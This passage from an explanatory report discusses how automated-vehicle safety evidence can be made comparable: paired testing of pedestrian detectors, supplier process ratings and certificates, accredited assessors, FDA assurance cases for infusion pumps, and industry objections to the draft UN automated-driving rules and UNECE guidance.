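A carmaker also needs fewer images to detect a difference between two detectors if it tests both on the same ones. Suppose A's detector misses 120 of 10,000 pedestrians and B's misses 150. If the tests used different pedestrians, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 15 times even if the detectors were equally good. On a common test, the carmaker can set aside the pedestrians whom both detectors found or both missed. If both missed the same 100, A alone missed 20 and B alone missed 50. Equally good detectors would split those 70 misses about evenly,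 and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

Label errors also matter less, since Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but mostly left their ranking unchanged. However, the ranking applies only to the conditions in the test, and a detector trained for one camera may do badly on images from another. The test images also have to stay secret, and somebody has to replace them from time to time.

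Regulators have taken only partial steps towards common tests of automated vehicles. The European Union sets common parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use. The draft UN rules allowed but did not require an authority to run its own confirmatory tests, and according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation they did not define the scenarios precisely. The Alliance suggested that the United States could instead use the results of voluntary standards or of its New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers, as a basis for recognition abroad. All these tests are of the whole vehicle, so their results could be used to compare two detectors only if the rest of the car were the same.

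Records from cars in use measure risk more directly than tests do. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls operational experience the true test of automated driving and asks for close monitoring. But a fleet that drives mostly by day will look safer than one that drives mostly at night, even if both use the same detector, so the records need the same breakdown by driving condition as the tests.

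Companies also have to count the same events. The Alliance complained that the draft UN definitions would include anyone who sought "medical attention", even a person who got a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor collision which damaged a sensor might count because the car needed towing. If one manufacturer reported all such cases and another left out the trivial ones, the more careful reporter would look more dangerous. A definition that excluded minor events would help, but it would leave fewer events to compare.

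Finally, records from the road come too late to help the carmaker choose between A and B. They can help with its next contract if the suppliers are still selling a similar model.

### Ratings, certificates and accredited assessors

A carmaker may prefer to rely on someone else's assessment, and process capability ratings provide a ready-made scale. SPICE grades a company's processes from level 0, where people generally fail to carry out the basic practices, to level 5, where they continuously improve them. Carmakers now use a descendant, Automotive SPICE, to rate their suppliers. A carmaker can use these ratings to judge which supplier is more likely to keep good records of its data.

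A process rating does not show a carmaker which detector misses fewer people. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, describe compliance with a process standard as at best a statistical guarantee about a class of devices, and no guarantee about any particular device. El Emam and colleagues' results also suggest that a small difference between two ratings may come from the assessors.

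A certificate lets a buyer compare suppliers only by whether they have one. A certificate against ISO/PAS 8800 could show that a supplier has a life cycle for its datasets and an assurance argument, but two suppliers with quite different thresholds could both qualify. The buyer also has to check what the certificate covers, because a certificate for a company's development process does not establish anything about a particular detector the company trained. Certificates are more useful for excluding suppliers that have skipped essential work than for choosing between suppliers that have done it.

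Accreditation is supposed to make assessors more alike. An accreditation body checks that an assessment organisation is competent and impartial before buyers rely on its reports. Guidance for individual assessors has a similar purpose. For example, the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) helps British assessors plan their work as their code of practice requires.

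Shared training and planning should reduce differences caused by carelessness, such as leaving out part of a case. They are less likely to settle whether 1,000 pedestrians at night are enough, because the code doesn't set a threshold. Using a single language model to review every case would remove differences between assessors, but if it overlooked the mix of day and night images in one case, it might do so in every case. To show that any of these measures works, someone would have to repeat the agreement study with accredited assessors and see whether kappa rises.

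### Infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked many medical device manufacturers for the same kind of safety case. According to Wassyng and colleagues, it strongly recommended that manufacturers submit an assurance case with each new infusion pump, a device that delivers fluids or drugs to a patient at a controlled rate. The FDA did so because an alarming number of pumps were failing and harming patients. The failing pumps came from many manufacturers, despite international standards for developing medical software.

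The FDA evaluates thousands of medical device submissions every year. Wassyng and colleagues expect that if every case has its own structure, neither manufacturers nor the regulator will become good at finding flaws in them. They propose that templates with acceptance criteria could replace the process standards, with one for infusion pumps and another for radiation treatment machines. They acknowledge that much work remains to show that this is feasible and effective.

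Industry guidance has made some progress toward comparable safety cases. TIR38, a technical report on safety cases for medical devices, includes a model for a generic device, a chapter on common mistakes and an annex with an infusion pump template from the trade association AdvaMed, according to its contents list at Standards.ie. The annex is informative, so manufacturers do not have to use it, and two pump makers may still submit quite different cases.

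Infusion pumps are well suited to common templates because they all do much the same job and have similar hazards, such as delivering too much of a drug. As with SW01, a single regulator also reads the submissions. If common templates do not lead to consistent judgements for infusion pumps, they are unlikely to do so for automated vehicles.

It is harder to tell whether the safety cases have made pumps safer. A fall in the number of failures would not be enough to show this, since manufacturers and hospitals may have changed other things at the same time.

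### The car industry's objections to the UN rules

Under the UN rules on automated driving, many manufacturers will present safety cases to many authorities. In its February 2026 comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation identified several points on which authorities could reach different verdicts.

One of the Alliance's objections was that the draft did not specify how many scenarios manufacturers had to test to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, which it said would create an "infinite test space". This objection is well founded, because if one authority accepts 500 scenarios and another requires 5,000, the same car could pass in one country and fail in the other. The Alliance raised a similar objection to the comparison with a competent and careful human driver, quoting NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards do not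 yet exist.

A number alone would not be enough, however, because a manufacturer could reach 5,000 by varying the speed slightly in the same few situations. A useful benchmark would also have to specify the range of conditions, as the detector template does.

The Alliance also found that the draft did not specify what qualifications the independent reviewers needed, whether they could work for the manufacturer, or who would be responsible if they approved an unsafe system. It wanted clear competence requirements but asked that a company's own staff be allowed to review systems if they are sufficiently separate from the developers, as ISO 26262 allows. Competence requirements would make verdicts more consistent. Internal reviewers would have easier access to the evidence, but each would see mainly one company's safety cases and have little to compare them with.

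The Alliance claimed that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft envisaged. It did not support this with a survey of authorities, and it had an interest in the conclusion because it opposed approval before sale in the United States. Authorities in the European Union have some relevant experience, since they already examine manufacturers' documentation for fully automated vehicles. But the concern about capacity is plausible for countries that are only now starting. The Alliance also warned that uneven assessment of simulation evidence could undermine the purpose of a common regulation.

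Adopting other comments by the Alliance would make comparison harder. It objected to the prescribed structure of claims, arguments and evidence because manufacturers have already organised their safety work in other ways, and rebuilding it would be expensive. The expense is real, but without a common structure each authority would have to review a differently organised document for every manufacturer. The Alliance also opposed detailed rules on simulation, including requirements to record the qualifications of individual staff. It would prefer regulators to set measurable results and leave the process to the manufacturer, which would make verdicts easier to compare if people could agree on which results to require.

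### The UN guidance document

Governments are trying to reduce such differences with a guidance and interpretation document. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, says in its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) that the guidance is meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets the text of the rules beside explanations and examples in a table. It covers, among other things, how to structure a safety case, judge the credibility of a simulation and carry out confirmatory tests. A template for reports from cars in service includes thresholds for critical occurrences, which could help with the problem of counting different events.

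The document gives authorities a shared interpretation of the rules, so their verdicts should become more consistent. It is not yet known by how much, because governments have not adopted the document. According to UNECE, some countries wanted to finish sooner than planned, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

The guidance will also have limited authority. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would clarify that the guidance adds no requirements, that its examples are not compulsory, and that assessors must judge each safety case individually because systems differ in their features and operational design domains. This is sensible for a robot taxi and a motorway truck, which need different evidence, but less helpful for two cars that do the same job in the same city, because two authorities could follow the guidance and still require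 different numbers of night-time tests.
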